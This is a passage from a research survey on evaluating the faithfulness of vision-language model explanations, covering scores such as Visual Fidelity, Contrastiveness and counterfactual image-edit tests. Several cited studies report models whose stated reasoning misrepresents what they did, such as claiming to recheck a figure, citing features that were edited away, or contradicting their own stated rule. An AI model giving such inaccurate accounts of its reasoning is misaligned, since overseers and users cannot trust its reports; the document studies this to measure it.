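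Finally, the score weights all claims equally. In another A-OKVQA question, the options for describing a surface are barren, crowded, minimalist and empty. The right answer is crowded, but LLaVA-v1.5-7B chose empty, explaining that there were no other objects on the surface and that a black cat was sitting in front of a computer screen. This explanation scored 0.50, although the model's argument depends entirely on the claim that there are no other objects. Three more correct remarks about the cat would have raised the score, even though the cat has little bearing on the answer.

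The natural remedy is to weight claims by importance, and Uppaal and colleagues use a simple version of this. Their second prompt, used to find sentences that a model should rewrite, tells the judge to ignore errors in background details and flag only those that matter to the question. However, the judge then has to decide which details matter. For example, it could dismiss a shadow's position as background even when the shadow shows the time of day.

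### Whether a model should check its own text

The easiest verifier to use is the model that wrote the explanation, since it already has the image. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested whether models use the image to correct their own reasoning. They inserted one false sentence at the start of the reasoning of ten open-weight VLMs that reason before answering. In one case, the image showed a black cap and the inserted sentence described it as red. The image remained available throughout, so the model could have corrected the error.

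The team counted only questions that a model had answered correctly both with no inserted sentence and with a true one, so difficulty with the question or the picture cannot explain most of the failures.

On photographs of everyday scenes, the models recovered and gave the right answer in 50% of cases, and gave the answer implied by the false sentence in 46%. Accuracy stayed at 94% when the inserted sentence had no factual content, so inserting a sentence did little harm by itself. When the team replaced the image with a written description that included the true fact, recovery rose to 86%. The models could evidently overrule their own reasoning, but they did so far more often when the evidence was text.

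The contrast was smaller in other domains. Recovery from the image was 69% for charts and 78% for mathematics problems shown as pictures, perhaps because a false number tends to conflict with other numbers nearby, while a red cap in an everyday scene is as believable as a black one. Models also varied widely on everyday scenes, from 84% for Gemma-4-26B to 16% for ERNIE-4.5-VL.

Average recovery was only 47.5% even when a model had given its original answer a probability above 99%, so uncertainty about the image does not explain these results. Models that adopted the false claim still directed attention to the object in question, as far as internal measurements can show, but their reasoning almost never contained doubts about the claim. Starting the false sentence with "Looking at the image", a phrase that would presumably reassure a human reader, lowered recovery on everyday scenes for all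 ten models.

Telling a model to check a claim only partly solves the problem. After the false claim, Lyu and colleagues added a sentence in which the model proposes to check it against the image. This raised recovery on everyday scenes by 2 to 15 percentage points. But when the inserted claim was true, the same sentence made some models abandon correct answers, and one lost more than a fifth of its correct answers on charts. Training on examples of successful recovery worked better, raising recovery across the three domains from 61% to 88% for InternVL3.5-8B and from 70% to 85% for MiMo-VL-7B.

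In these experiments, the model is in the middle of its reasoning. A verifier for Visual Fidelity instead starts a fresh conversation with none of the earlier text, which should make checking easier. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement with six open-weight VLMs and medical images. Each model judged proposed answers in a fresh conversation, without being told which model had produced them. When the models judged their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. For all six, the odds of accepting their own errors were 2.3 to 8.5 times the odds of accepting other models' errors.

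In a smaller comparison by Jin and colleagues, models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical questions than on general ones, so 71% is too pessimistic for a question about a bottle. A model's preference for its own errors is more worrying, because hiding the proposed answer did not remove the cause of that preference. When a model answered the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it repeated the same error or a compatible one 79.0% of the time. Starting a new conversation removes the earlier answer but doesn't change how the model perceives the image.

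Uppaal and colleagues found that outside checking worked much better than self-checking. They had a 7B model rewrite any sentence that a checker flagged as unfaithful. On one benchmark, 8.4% of the model's perception sentences were unfaithful without a checker, 6.5% when the model checked itself, and 1.7% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the checker. The judge for these figures was Claude 4 Sonnet, which is closely related to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and this relationship may have made the 1.7% result look better than it was. But with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a checker from another company, the figure was 2.1%, so the relationship cannot explain most of the gain.

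The verifier swaps by He and colleagues are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was better than GPT-4o at separating right answers from wrong ones, both for GPT-4o's answers and for its own. The first result fits the idea that models overlook their own mistakes, but given the second, Qwen may just have been a stricter verifier.

### Mistakes that different models share

Using a different model as the verifier is sensible, but it helps only as far as the two models make different mistakes. Luo and colleagues took 452 real photographs and removed one essential part from the object in each, such as the handlebar of a bicycle or the spout of a kettle. They asked nine VLMs released in 2026 whether the part was visible, which is almost exactly the kind of question a Visual Fidelity verifier has to answer.

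The models detected that the part was missing in only 40% to 70% of the edited photographs, while people detected it in 98%. On the unedited originals, the same models were right 94% to 100% of the time, so they could interpret the question and recognise the part. On the edited photographs, they seem to have reported what such an object normally has. If an explanation mentioned the spout of a kettle that had been edited to remove it, many of these verifiers would confirm the spout was there, and the false claim would raise the score.

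All nine models failed to notice that something was missing in 73 of the photographs. If the models had erred independently at their observed rates, all nine would be expected to fail together on fewer than one photograph. Some photographs are harder than others, but most annotators answered correctly on every one of these 73. The photographs are deliberately unusual, so the figures overstate the risk for an ordinary kettle. The figures are more relevant to someone checking whether a part has broken off.

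Models from the same developer tend to be the most alike. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) calculated that 17 VLMs from eight families were worth only about 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters because their errors overlap. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) compares which images models are insensitive to, meaning that blurring part of the image changes the output little. The correlation averaged 0.51 between models of the same family and 0.37 between models of different families.

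A verifier from another model family is therefore moderately better. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) has two models judge the same claims and reports that using models from different families makes their errors less correlated but does not remove the blind spot.

The wording of a question can also bias a verifier towards answering "yes". *SAGE* (2026) describes a photograph of a sign that reads "Moorgreen Hospital". When asked whether the sign identified Stobhill Hospital, the model gave "yes" a probability of 98.6%, even though that name came from the question, not the sign.

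*Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes a verifier that was given a video frame and a claim, and asked whether the image supported the claim. It approved all 40 claims in the test set, including some deliberately made false. Given a frame from an animated film with no car in it, the verifier confirmed that the car was blue. The fault was discovered only because the test set included false claims, a check that anyone setting up a Visual Fidelity score could copy with little effort.

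Jin and colleagues' method avoids leading questions by asking for a detail without suggesting it. The model first answers the original question again without seeing the proposed answer. If the two answers differ, it writes a neutral question about the visible detail that would decide between them. A fresh copy of the model answers that question from the image without seeing either answer, and the method keeps the proposed answer only if the observation supports it.

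For the photograph with the clock, the rival answer might be "afternoon" and the neutral question "What time does the clock show?" The question would bring in the decisive detail that the explanation left out, which Visual Fidelity cannot do. In the medical tests, the method accepted wrong answers less often, by 14.6 percentage points, than the best alternative that also hid the proposed answer. In an earlier trial of the same idea, the neutral check caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones.

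## Checking that the explanation rules out the other answers

Contrastiveness, the second score from He and colleagues, compares how strongly an explanation supports the given answer with how strongly it supports the other possible answers. It is meant to catch explanations that omit details such as the time on the clock in the noon example.

The three older, text-only scores mostly look at the given answer alone, and they rate the noon explanation very highly.

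### Three scores made for text

The first is simulatability, the degree to which an observer can predict what a model will answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, turned it into a score for written explanations. They trained a small language model, the simulator, to predict another model's answers, sometimes with that model's explanation and sometimes without. The score for one explanation is

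1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x]

where x is the question, e the explanation and ŷ the model's answer. Each term is 1 if the simulator predicts ŷ correctly from the inputs after the bar, and 0 if it does not. An explanation scores 1 if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one, and −1 if it does the opposite.

An explanation can score well on this measure by just stating the answer, which is called label leakage. Hase and colleagues estimate that human-written explanations give the answer away about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. The team therefore separated explanations that reveal the answer on their own from the rest, averaged the score within each group, and averaged the two results.

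The simulator has to predict the model's answer, whether or not that answer is right. An explanation that makes a wrong answer easy to predict therefore counts as a good explanation.

He and colleagues use a much simpler version, with no simulator and no comparison with a prediction made without the explanation. They hide the given answer wherever it appears in the explanation, have a language model combine the question and answer into a statement, and use an entailment model to estimate the probability that the statement follows from the explanation. The noon explanation scores 0.98 because it says the sun is at its highest point, which supports noon even with the word "noon" hidden.

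The second score, informativeness, comes from Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*. They wanted to penalise explanations that only repeat the question and answer. If the question is where mushrooms can be kept fresh and the answer is the refrigerator, the empty explanation is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." REV uses two trained models. One predicts the answer y from this restatement b, and the other from the restatement together with the real explanation r. The score is the difference in log probability:

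REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

A positive score means the explanation adds information in favour of the answer, zero means it adds nothing, and a negative score means it does not support the answer. Chen and colleagues point out that the explanation of a wrong answer can score above zero, so REV cannot replace a measure of accuracy.

He and colleagues reduced this to a yes-or-no test. GPT-4o splits the explanation into pieces of information and discards any that mean the same as the answer statement. If anything is left, the score is 1. Almost every explanation passes, including the single sentence about the man in pink pajamas. A worked example in GPT-4o's instructions even keeps a remark dismissing the other options as irrelevant. The noon explanation mentions a clock, a building and some shadows, so it scores 1.00.

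The third score is commonsense plausibility. *Vera* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a model trained on about seven million true and false statements to rate a statement's plausibility from 0 to 1. It is meant to catch mistakes such as ChatGPT's claim that a marble would sink in mercury because the marble is less dense. Liu and colleagues limit its use to statements that make sense without further context and that people can judge from common knowledge. A claim about the shadows in one photograph meets neither condition. He and colleagues applied the model unchanged, and it gave the noon explanation 0.88, presumably because nothing in the text conflicts with how clocks and sunlight work.

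In a sense, all three scores are right, because the explanation does support noon, add information and agree with common sense. But an explanation can do all three even if the answer is wrong.

The original versions have weaknesses too. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested scores on yes-or-no questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The average REV score was −0.038 for explanations made of relevant facts and 0.147 for explanations that only stated the answer. Leakage-adjusted simulatability was undefined when every explanation gave the answer away, because one of its two groups was empty.

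Researchers now also use simulatability to test faithfulness, by having an observer predict how the model will answer an altered question. The results conflict, perhaps because the tasks were different. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations helped with these predictions for every model evaluated. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of the five observers.

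### How Contrastiveness works

Contrastiveness starts from the simplified simulatability score and applies it to every option.

1. GPT-4o hides every mention of any answer option in the explanation. For the noon example, it hides "morning", "noon", "afternoon" and "dawn" wherever they occur.
2. GPT-4o turns the question and each option into a statement, such as "The photo reflects noon" and "The photo reflects the afternoon."
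3. An entailment model estimates, for each statement separately, the probability that it follows from the masked explanation.
4. The probability for the given answer, divided by the sum of the probabilities for all the options, is the score.

In symbols, with P for the masked explanation, h₀ for the statement of the given answer and h_j for the statement of option j:

S_Contr(E) = Pr(P entails h₀) / Σ_j Pr(P entails h_j)

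For the noon explanation, the entailment model gave noon 0.98, afternoon 0.72, and morning and dawn about 0.02 between them. The score is therefore

0.98 / (0.98 + 0.72 + 0.02) = 0.57

The simplified simulatability score uses only the 0.98. The 0.72 for afternoon, which is the right answer, is what brings Contrastiveness down.

The four probabilities add up to 1.72 because the entailment model scores each statement separately. The model comes from *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?* (Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). It takes a text and a statement, and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the statement is correct given the text. The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

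This model suits the task fairly well. Sanyal and colleagues trained it to tell which of two statements a text supports better, and tested it partly on multiple-choice questions with the options rewritten as statements. They also used it to filter several attempts at each question, discarding those whose reasoning did not support the answer, and then took a majority vote over the rest. This raised accuracy by 6% on average across three sets of multiple-choice questions, so weak support for an answer seems to be a sign of error, at least in text.

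The number of options affects what a Contrastiveness score means. An explanation that supports every option equally scores 0.25 with four options and 0.10 with ten, the number in MMMU-Pro questions. A score of 0.57 is therefore a stronger result with ten options than with four. With any number of options, a score above 0.5 means the given answer has more support than all the others combined.

### Why ruling out the alternatives matters

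Ideally, a score would directly measure whether an explanation includes the detail that settles the question, but someone has to know what that detail is. If the noon explanation had not mentioned a clock, a reader without the photograph would have no reason to ask about one.

He and colleagues get around this by checking how many answers an explanation leaves plausible. An explanation that contained every relevant detail would leave only one. If an explanation leaves two, something is missing, even if nobody can say what. The noon explanation supports afternoon almost as well as noon, so it is missing a detail, which the time on the clock would supply.

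The inference works in only one direction. An explanation can rule out every other answer without containing the decisive detail, because an invented detail can exclude them just as well. If the model had written that the clock shows exactly twelve and that it is daytime, support for afternoon would presumably drop sharply and the score would approach 1 whatever the clock really showed, because the score does not use the image.

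One of He and colleagues' examples comes close to this. A VizWiz user sent a dim, blurred photograph and asked what it was. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "keyboard" and explained that the object seemed to be an electronic keyboard or synthesizer, with keys like a piano's, next to a computer monitor. Crowd workers had given answers such as "monitor", "laptop" and "TV", so the model's answer counted as wrong. The explanation scored 0.999 for contrastiveness, since piano keys rule out a monitor or a television.

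He and colleagues think the photograph shows a keyboard and that the model's answer is defensible. The Visual Fidelity verifier also confirmed every detail. But Contrastiveness would have been 0.999 even if the picture had shown no keys, so a high score is little reason to trust an explanation until its details have been checked against the image.

### Open questions need invented alternatives

VizWiz questions come without answer options, so He and colleagues had GPT-4o write three hard negatives for each one, meaning wrong answers plausible enough to compete with the right one. They told it to write short phrases that name something visible or common in the setting, and that a model might guess if it were not paying close attention. They also told it not to use synonyms of the right answer, such as "bicycle" for "bike".

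To test this method, the team replaced the original options in the A-OKVQA questions with newly generated ones. The table shows the discriminability of Contrastiveness, which is the gap between its average scores on right and wrong answers.

| Model that answered | Original options | Generated alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.248 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.283 | 0.158 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 0.243 | 0.112 |

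The gap shrank by about 0.13 for each model, roughly half its original size, but remained statistically significant. He and colleagues attribute the decrease to harder alternatives. The average similarity between the right answer and the alternatives rose from 0.424 to 0.468, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

That change is small to account for losing half of the gap, and the published examples suggest another reason. For a question about a coating, the right answer was "frosting", the original alternatives were polish, paint and varnish, and the generated ones were buttercream, whipped cream and glaze. For a question about where people were playing with a body board, the right answer was "room" and one generated alternative was "living room". Buttercream is a kind of frosting and a living room is a room, so a good explanation of the right answer need not exclude either. These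 alternatives lower the scores of right answers without revealing any fault in the explanation.

A more serious problem for practical use is that the prompt for writing hard negatives includes the correct answer, which an app that describes photographs for blind people does not have.

Including the correct answer can also distort a test of the score. When a model answers wrongly, its mistake is often the kind of careless guess that GPT-4o has to invent, so one of the negatives may be the model's own answer or a close synonym. The two would then share the support, and the score would fall to around 0.5. The low score would seem to detect the error, but it would depend on knowing the correct answer in advance.

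The opposite risk is that GPT-4o may not list the correct answer as a negative, in which case the most important alternative is missing unless the scorer adds it separately. Without "afternoon" among the options, the noon explanation would have scored 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.02), or 0.98, instead of 0.57. In the VizWiz example where a model mistook bacon bits for spices, the listed alternatives were a pen, a laser pointer and a small torch. An explanation about seasoning food would easily rule these out, but it fits bacon bits quite well.

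A deployed system has to produce alternative answers without knowing the correct one. For text questions, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, get the alternatives from the model itself. They either use beam search, which finds several of the model's most likely answers, or ask the model to list candidates. They use these alternatives to correct the model's stated confidence, but Contrastiveness could use alternatives produced the same way.

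A model that has misread an image may leave the correct answer out when it lists alternatives. The model that said "spices", for example, might well list salt, pepper and herbs. Asking a second model to answer the question from the photograph would help if the two models make different mistakes. If their answers differed, the second model's answer would be a plausible alternative, since a model gave it after seeing the same image. Neither approach guarantees that the list includes the right answer, so a high score on an open question always depends on which alternatives are on the list.

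A test can also do without alternative answers. In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026) had a judge model answer each question using a VLM's reasoning trace but not the image. On most benchmarks, the judge was about as accurate as the VLM. Sammani and colleagues conclude that the traces contain the information behind the answers, but a trace often states its conclusion, so the judge may sometimes have copied it. To score a single explanation this way, one could hide the answer and check whether the judge reaches the same one. However, a judge that read about the sun at its peak would probably still say noon, so this test resembles simulatability more than Contrastiveness.

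### Misleading scores

The published examples from LLaVA-v1.5-7B show how Contrastiveness can fail even when the list of options is reasonable. The simplified simulatability score is useful here because it gives a good estimate of the fraction's numerator.

| Answer | Correct? | Simulatability | Contrastiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icing (on cupcakes) | Yes | 0.391 | 0.996 |
| Pink (trousers) | Yes | 0.025 | 0.073 |
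| Empty (a surface) | No, crowded | 0.964 | 0.393 |

The score for "pink" is low because masking hides that word, and the rest of the one-sentence explanation about the pajamas doesn't indicate any colour. For many questions about colour, text or number, the word that describes the visible evidence is also the answer, so a good explanation, such as "The trousers are pink", may add little to the answer.

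With four options, an explanation with no information about colour should score about 0.25, but this one scored 0.073. If the probability for pink was about 0.025, as the simulatability score suggests, then the probabilities for blue, red and green must add up to about 0.32. The entailment model apparently rates those colours as more likely for the man's clothes. Sanyal and colleagues intended their model to fill in background knowledge that a text leaves out, so when the text is uninformative, the score may mainly reflect which answers the model already rates as likely.

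Similar expectations may have favored "icing", since an entailment model hardly needs an explanation to prefer icing to mayo on a cupcake. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found a comparable shortcut when they used large language models to predict another model's answers. On several datasets, a simulator that saw only the task and the names of the possible answers matched more than 70% of the other model's predictions, and explanations improved this only slightly. Half of that model's predictions were wrong, so a simulator that always gave the right answer would have matched just 50%. The actual simulator seems to have solved the tasks itself and made many of the same mistakes.

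Hase and colleagues' original score guards against this by subtracting what the simulator can predict without the explanation. Contrastiveness has no such step, but one would be easy to add. Running the same calculation with a blank explanation would show how much of the 0.996 comes from the question and options alone.

Masking can also hide too little. With the word "noon" masked, the noon explanation still describes the sun at its highest point, which practically defines noon. Jiang and colleagues argue that simply masking the parts that reveal the answer does not work for free-text explanations, because those parts are entangled with the real reasons. Poché and colleagues similarly point out that synonyms can reveal an answer even when its name is hidden.

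In the "empty" example, some of the options overlap in meaning. The explanation's claim that there was nothing else on the surface fits the alternatives "barren" and "minimalist" about as well as "empty". If the probability for "empty" was close to 0.96, the other three options must have received about 1.5 in total, and little of that can have come from "crowded".

The explanation scored only 0.393, mainly because two options were near-synonyms of the wrong answer. The true answer had little effect on the score. If the surface really had been empty, the same explanation would have been accurate and would still have scored 0.393, so the low score shouldn't count as a success.

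Wang and Stengel-Eskin have a remedy for overlapping alternatives. They use an entailment model to give an alternative less weight if it does not contradict the main answer, or if other alternatives already imply it. They also never let the denominator fall below 1. Applied to Contrastiveness, with p for the entailment probabilities, this would give

S = p₀ / max(1, p₀ + Σ_j p_j · u_j · c_j)

where the sum runs over the alternatives, u_j is smaller for an alternative that duplicates others, and c_j is the probability that it contradicts the given answer. The weights matter a great deal in their own experiments. In one test on trivia questions, removing them raised the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 0.171 to 0.358.

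The minimum of 1 prevents a high score when an explanation supports none of the answers. If an explanation gives its own answer a probability of 0.02 and each of three alternatives 0.001, it scores 0.87 with the original formula but 0.02 with the minimum.

These repairs would make Contrastiveness a better measure of whether an explanation excludes real alternatives, but they might not make it better at flagging errors. "Barren" and "minimalist" would lose most of their weight, and the score for the wrong answer, "empty", would rise from 0.393 to about 0.96, while the score for the correct answer, "icing", would fall from 0.996 to about 0.39. To find out that the surface was not empty, a reader would still have to check the photograph.

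### Agreement with human judgement

He and colleagues compared Contrastiveness with the judgements of the same two experts who assessed Visual Fidelity, again on 100 explanations. Without seeing the images, the experts judged whether each explanation fitted its answer and gave enough detail to reject all the other answers. The pass mark for the automatic score was again 0.5.

Cohen's kappa was 0.44 between the score and one expert and 0.39 between the score and the other. The score therefore agrees with each expert almost as well as the experts agree with each other (0.46). But their ratings are not a very firm standard, because they agreed less here than on Visual Fidelity, where their kappa was 0.68.

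The task does not seem well defined, although He et al. take the agreement between the experts as confirmation that it is. The instructions let an explanation eliminate the other answers either by arguing against them or by arguing strongly for its own. The noon explanation could pass if a strong argument for its own answer is enough, because it makes an emphatic case about the sun. But it should fail if it has to argue against the other answers, since it gives no reason to reject afternoon. The automatic score passes it with a cut-off of 0.5.

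## Testing whether the answer depends on the evidence cited

An explanation can score well on both Visual Fidelity and Contrastiveness even if the model never used the evidence it cites, as may have happened with the icing on the cupcakes.

Evaluators can use an intervention to help test whether an answer depends on the evidence cited. They change what the model cited and ask the same question again. If they replace the icing on the cupcakes with butter and the model still answers "icing", its answer can't have depended much on what was on the cupcakes.

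Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into an automatic procedure (EDCT) in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*. EDCT makes small changes to the image, called counterfactual edits, that each alter one thing the explanation cites. It needs no access to a model's internals, so it also works on commercial models.

### From an explanation to an edited image

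1. The VLM answers a question and then, in the same conversation, explains its answer by listing the most important visual features.
2. A language model extracts the features that the explanation presents as support, such as the red colour of a car or the car itself. The team uses at most two per explanation, starting with the most important.
3. A language model writes an instruction that changes one feature and keeps the rest of the scene, and an image editor carries it out. The result has to be physically possible, so a firefighter may hold a cello but may not be made of water.
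4. A program checks that the edit stayed local.
5. The VLM receives the edited image with the original question, and answers and explains again.
6. A language model acts as judge and decides whether the new answer and the new explanation fit the edited scene.

In the fourth step, one model finds the target object and another outlines it. The program then aligns the two images and counts the pixels that changed. An edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30% of those outside it did. The team retries failed edits once, which fixes about a fifth of them, and excludes the rest from the score.

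The check seems to work well in practice, though the 30% allowance looks generous. An edit that repainted a quarter of the background would pass, and the background might then be what changed the answer. But when two people reviewed 128 edits, the program's result on whether an edit was valid matched their judgments in 90% and 95% of cases.

The judge makes two yes-or-no decisions about each edit. Answer Consistency (AC) is 1 if the new answer fits the edited scene, and 0 otherwise. Explanation Faithfulness (EF) is 1 if the new explanation relies only on evidence that is still valid after the edit. The Counterfactual Consistency Score (CCS) for edit i is their product, and the score for the whole explanation is the average over its k edits:

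CCS_i = AC_i × EF_i

CCS = (1/k) Σ_i CCS_i

In the paper's main example, a model cites a racket's stringed hitting surface as the reason for its answer. The editor replaces the strings with a solid surface like a paddle's. When asked again, the model gives the same answer and still refers to the strings. The answer no longer fits the picture and the explanation cites a feature that is no longer there, so the score is 0 × 0 = 0. If the model had changed its answer but still mentioned strings, the score would have been 1 × 0 = 0. If the model had cited a second feature and passed the same test on it, the explanation as a whole would have scored 0.5.

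### When the answer may stay the same

A model can be right to keep its answer after some of the cited evidence is removed. Suppose it recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, and the editor removes the headlights. The tyres and windscreen are still enough to identify the car, so Ding and colleagues call the unchanged answer valid invariance. The answer passes. The explanation also passes if it relies on the remaining features or notes that the headlights are missing, but it fails if it still cites the headlights.

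In the 2025 version of the test, Ding and colleagues required that altering a feature cited as decisive produce a predictable change in the output. That stricter rule would penalise a model when several good reasons supported its answer. The newer rule is fairer, but it relies more on the judge, which must decide whether the remaining evidence is enough. The judge is given neither image, so it has to infer the scene from the editing instructions and both sets of answers and explanations.

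In another of the paper's examples, a model identifies a sport as rugby because of the oval ball. The editor replaces the ball on the tee with a round soccer ball, but the model still answers rugby and still describes an oval ball. The judge can't see the photograph, so it can't tell whether other evidence, such as the players' kit or any goalposts, still makes "rugby" a reasonable answer. The explanation scores 0 either way, because it cites an oval ball that is no longer there. The judgement about the explanation is therefore often firmer than the one about the answer. Ding and colleagues suggest giving future judges a human-verified description of the scene.

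### Results

The benchmark has 300 questions: 160 from OK-VQA, whose questions are about everyday photographs and require outside knowledge; 80 from DriveLM, which covers driving scenes; and 60 from 3DSRBench, which covers how objects are placed and oriented in three dimensions. The team picked questions likely to draw out descriptive explanations and to be sensitive to edits, so the results don't estimate how often explanations fail in ordinary use.

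| Model | Answer fits after first edit | Explanation fits after first edit | Overall CCS | CCS on 3D questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

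Even the best model failed about four in ten tests. All six models updated their answers more often than their explanations, and the gap was widest for Gemma3-27B. A model can evidently detect a change well enough to answer correctly and still cite evidence that is no longer there.

The ranking of the top models is uncertain. Over five complete runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.578 with a standard deviation of 0.036, which is larger than its lead over GLM-4.6V. Each model is also tested on edits based on its own explanations, so the tests are not equally hard. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably score higher.

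The choice of judge affects a CCS more than the choice of image editor does, so the score means little unless the judge is named. When the team replaced Qwen3-235B with GPT-5.2 as judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from about 0.60 to about 0.54, while changing the editor moved it by only 0.01. In the 2025 version, the same model scored 0.674 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge and 0.555 with Qwen3-235B. The higher score came from the judge in the tested model's own family, which may be a sign of bias. But the judge also chose which features to edit, so the two tests differed in more than the scoring.

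People mostly agree with the automatic scores. Two annotators gave the same verdict on 88 of 100 edits, and the automatic verdict matched theirs on 83 of those 88 (94%). That figure excludes the 12 edits on which the annotators disagreed. Over all 100 edits, the three verdicts agreed 83% of the time. If the annotators and the automatic scorer had each passed 60% of the edits at random, any two of them would have agreed only about half the time.

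### What a failure means, and what a pass means

Ding and colleagues treat a failure as evidence that the explanation is inconsistent with the model's behaviour. They caution that a pass does not prove the explanation is faithful, because it shows only that these particular edits revealed no inconsistency.

The model starts afresh with each edited image, so it will pass if it recognizes and describes what each one shows, however it reached its first answer. In one example, a model calls a cat a domestic shorthair and cites its coat. The editor gives the cat Siamese markings, and the model answers "Siam" and describes the new markings. The score is 1, which shows that the answer responds to a Siamese coat. But "domestic shorthair" is a fair guess for almost any cat, so the model might have said it without relying much on the coat in the first photograph.

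A failure can also have more than one cause. Ding and colleagues say that the model in the racket example may be misreading the edited image or relying on prior expectations. If it misread the paddle as having strings and answered accordingly, its explanation might still describe what led to the answer. VLMs often report the parts an object normally has, as Luo and colleagues showed with kettles without spouts. In a small side experiment by Ding and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B counted the axles on vehicles correctly in 69% of the original images and 34.5% of the edited ones. Some of the low scores, perhaps especially on 3D questions, probably reflect poor perception more than unfaithful explanations.

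Poor perception can't be the whole explanation, though. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked models to state a rule for how much of an object must be a given colour before they would call it that colour. They then showed the models line drawings that were coloured in from 0% to 100% and asked what colour each object was. There is no right answer for a half-coloured apple, so the test measures only whether the model follows its own rule.

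GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases when the object had a strong usual colour. In one case, it set the threshold at 50% and described the apple as mostly white, but answered red. The models could estimate the coloured share accurately, so they weren't misreading the drawings. The 173 people who took the same test kept to their rules, once Nemitz and colleagues allowed for a known tendency to overestimate how much of a drawing is coloured. The drawings are artificial, but this is clearer evidence of unfaithfulness than most EDCT failures, because the model's answer contradicted its stated rule even though it had identified the relevant fact.

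EDCT also has trouble with explanations that cite things the image doesn't contain. The noon explanation relies on shadows that show the sun at its peak, but the image has no such shadows for an editor to remove. If a model cites an object that doesn't exist, the program has nothing to outline, so the edit would presumably fail the check and drop out of the score. It makes sense to check an explanation's claims against the image first, then test dependence only on the true ones.

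### Removing or replacing the image

Asking the question without the image is much easier than editing the image. *Mirage* used this test to show that models keep much of their benchmark accuracy without images. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the images and 37.7% without them, compared with 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without images because it often refused to answer, which is the appropriate response when the image is missing.

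A drop in accuracy when the image is removed shows that a model uses the image, but not which part of it. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) found that seven VLMs fell to near chance on three benchmarks without the image. They then asked whether an object was present in pictures that contained it, but with the object's pixels blacked out. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL-32B said "yes" for 96% of the original pictures and 90% of the altered ones. When a black box covered the object and its immediate surroundings, it still said "yes" for 74%.

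Some of those answers are reasonable guesses, since a black silhouette can reveal what an object is and baseball players usually have gloves. But in a stricter test, Lan and colleagues replaced the object with an unrelated one, so the right answer was always "no". Six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases, apparently because the rest of the scene was enough to prompt that answer. A model can therefore pass the removal test even though the specific detail cited in its explanation makes little difference to its answer.

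Lan and colleagues also measured how strongly the models favoured "yes", using

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

This margin shrank after the edits even where the answer stayed "yes". Evidence can apparently contribute to an answer without deciding it, and a test that checks only the model's words, as EDCT does, will miss such contributions.

Another easy test is to keep the question and change the image. For each of 40 medical questions, Gu and colleagues found a new image that made one of the wrong options correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They take this as a sign that models rely on learned pairings of images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may have been harder. GPT-5 still chose the new correct answer about half the time, so it was not simply ignoring the image.

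The result also depends on which image replaces the original. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) used a black image, a wrong image from the same domain (such as another chest X-ray) and one from a different domain. Before being trained to decline, their models answered as if they had the right image in 45% to 88% of these tests, depending on the model. The training eliminated the problem for black images, but most of the remaining failures involved images from the same domain. A black image is therefore an easy test, and a model that passes it may still answer as if another patient's X-ray were the right one.

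### Swapping the image partway through the reasoning

Reasoning traces often contain sentences such as "Wait, let me check the figure again", which would reassure a reader who can't check the figure. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether models really look at the figure again when they write such sentences.

They let a model reason about one image, added a sentence of this kind to the end of its reasoning, and replaced the image with a nearly identical one that had a different correct answer. In one pair, an angle in a diagram changes from 60° to 50°. The model then continued writing with full access to the new image. If it really looked again, it should have noticed the change and corrected its answer. They built 800 such pairs and tested 15 open-weight models. Five volunteers, each given 50 pairs, found every difference.

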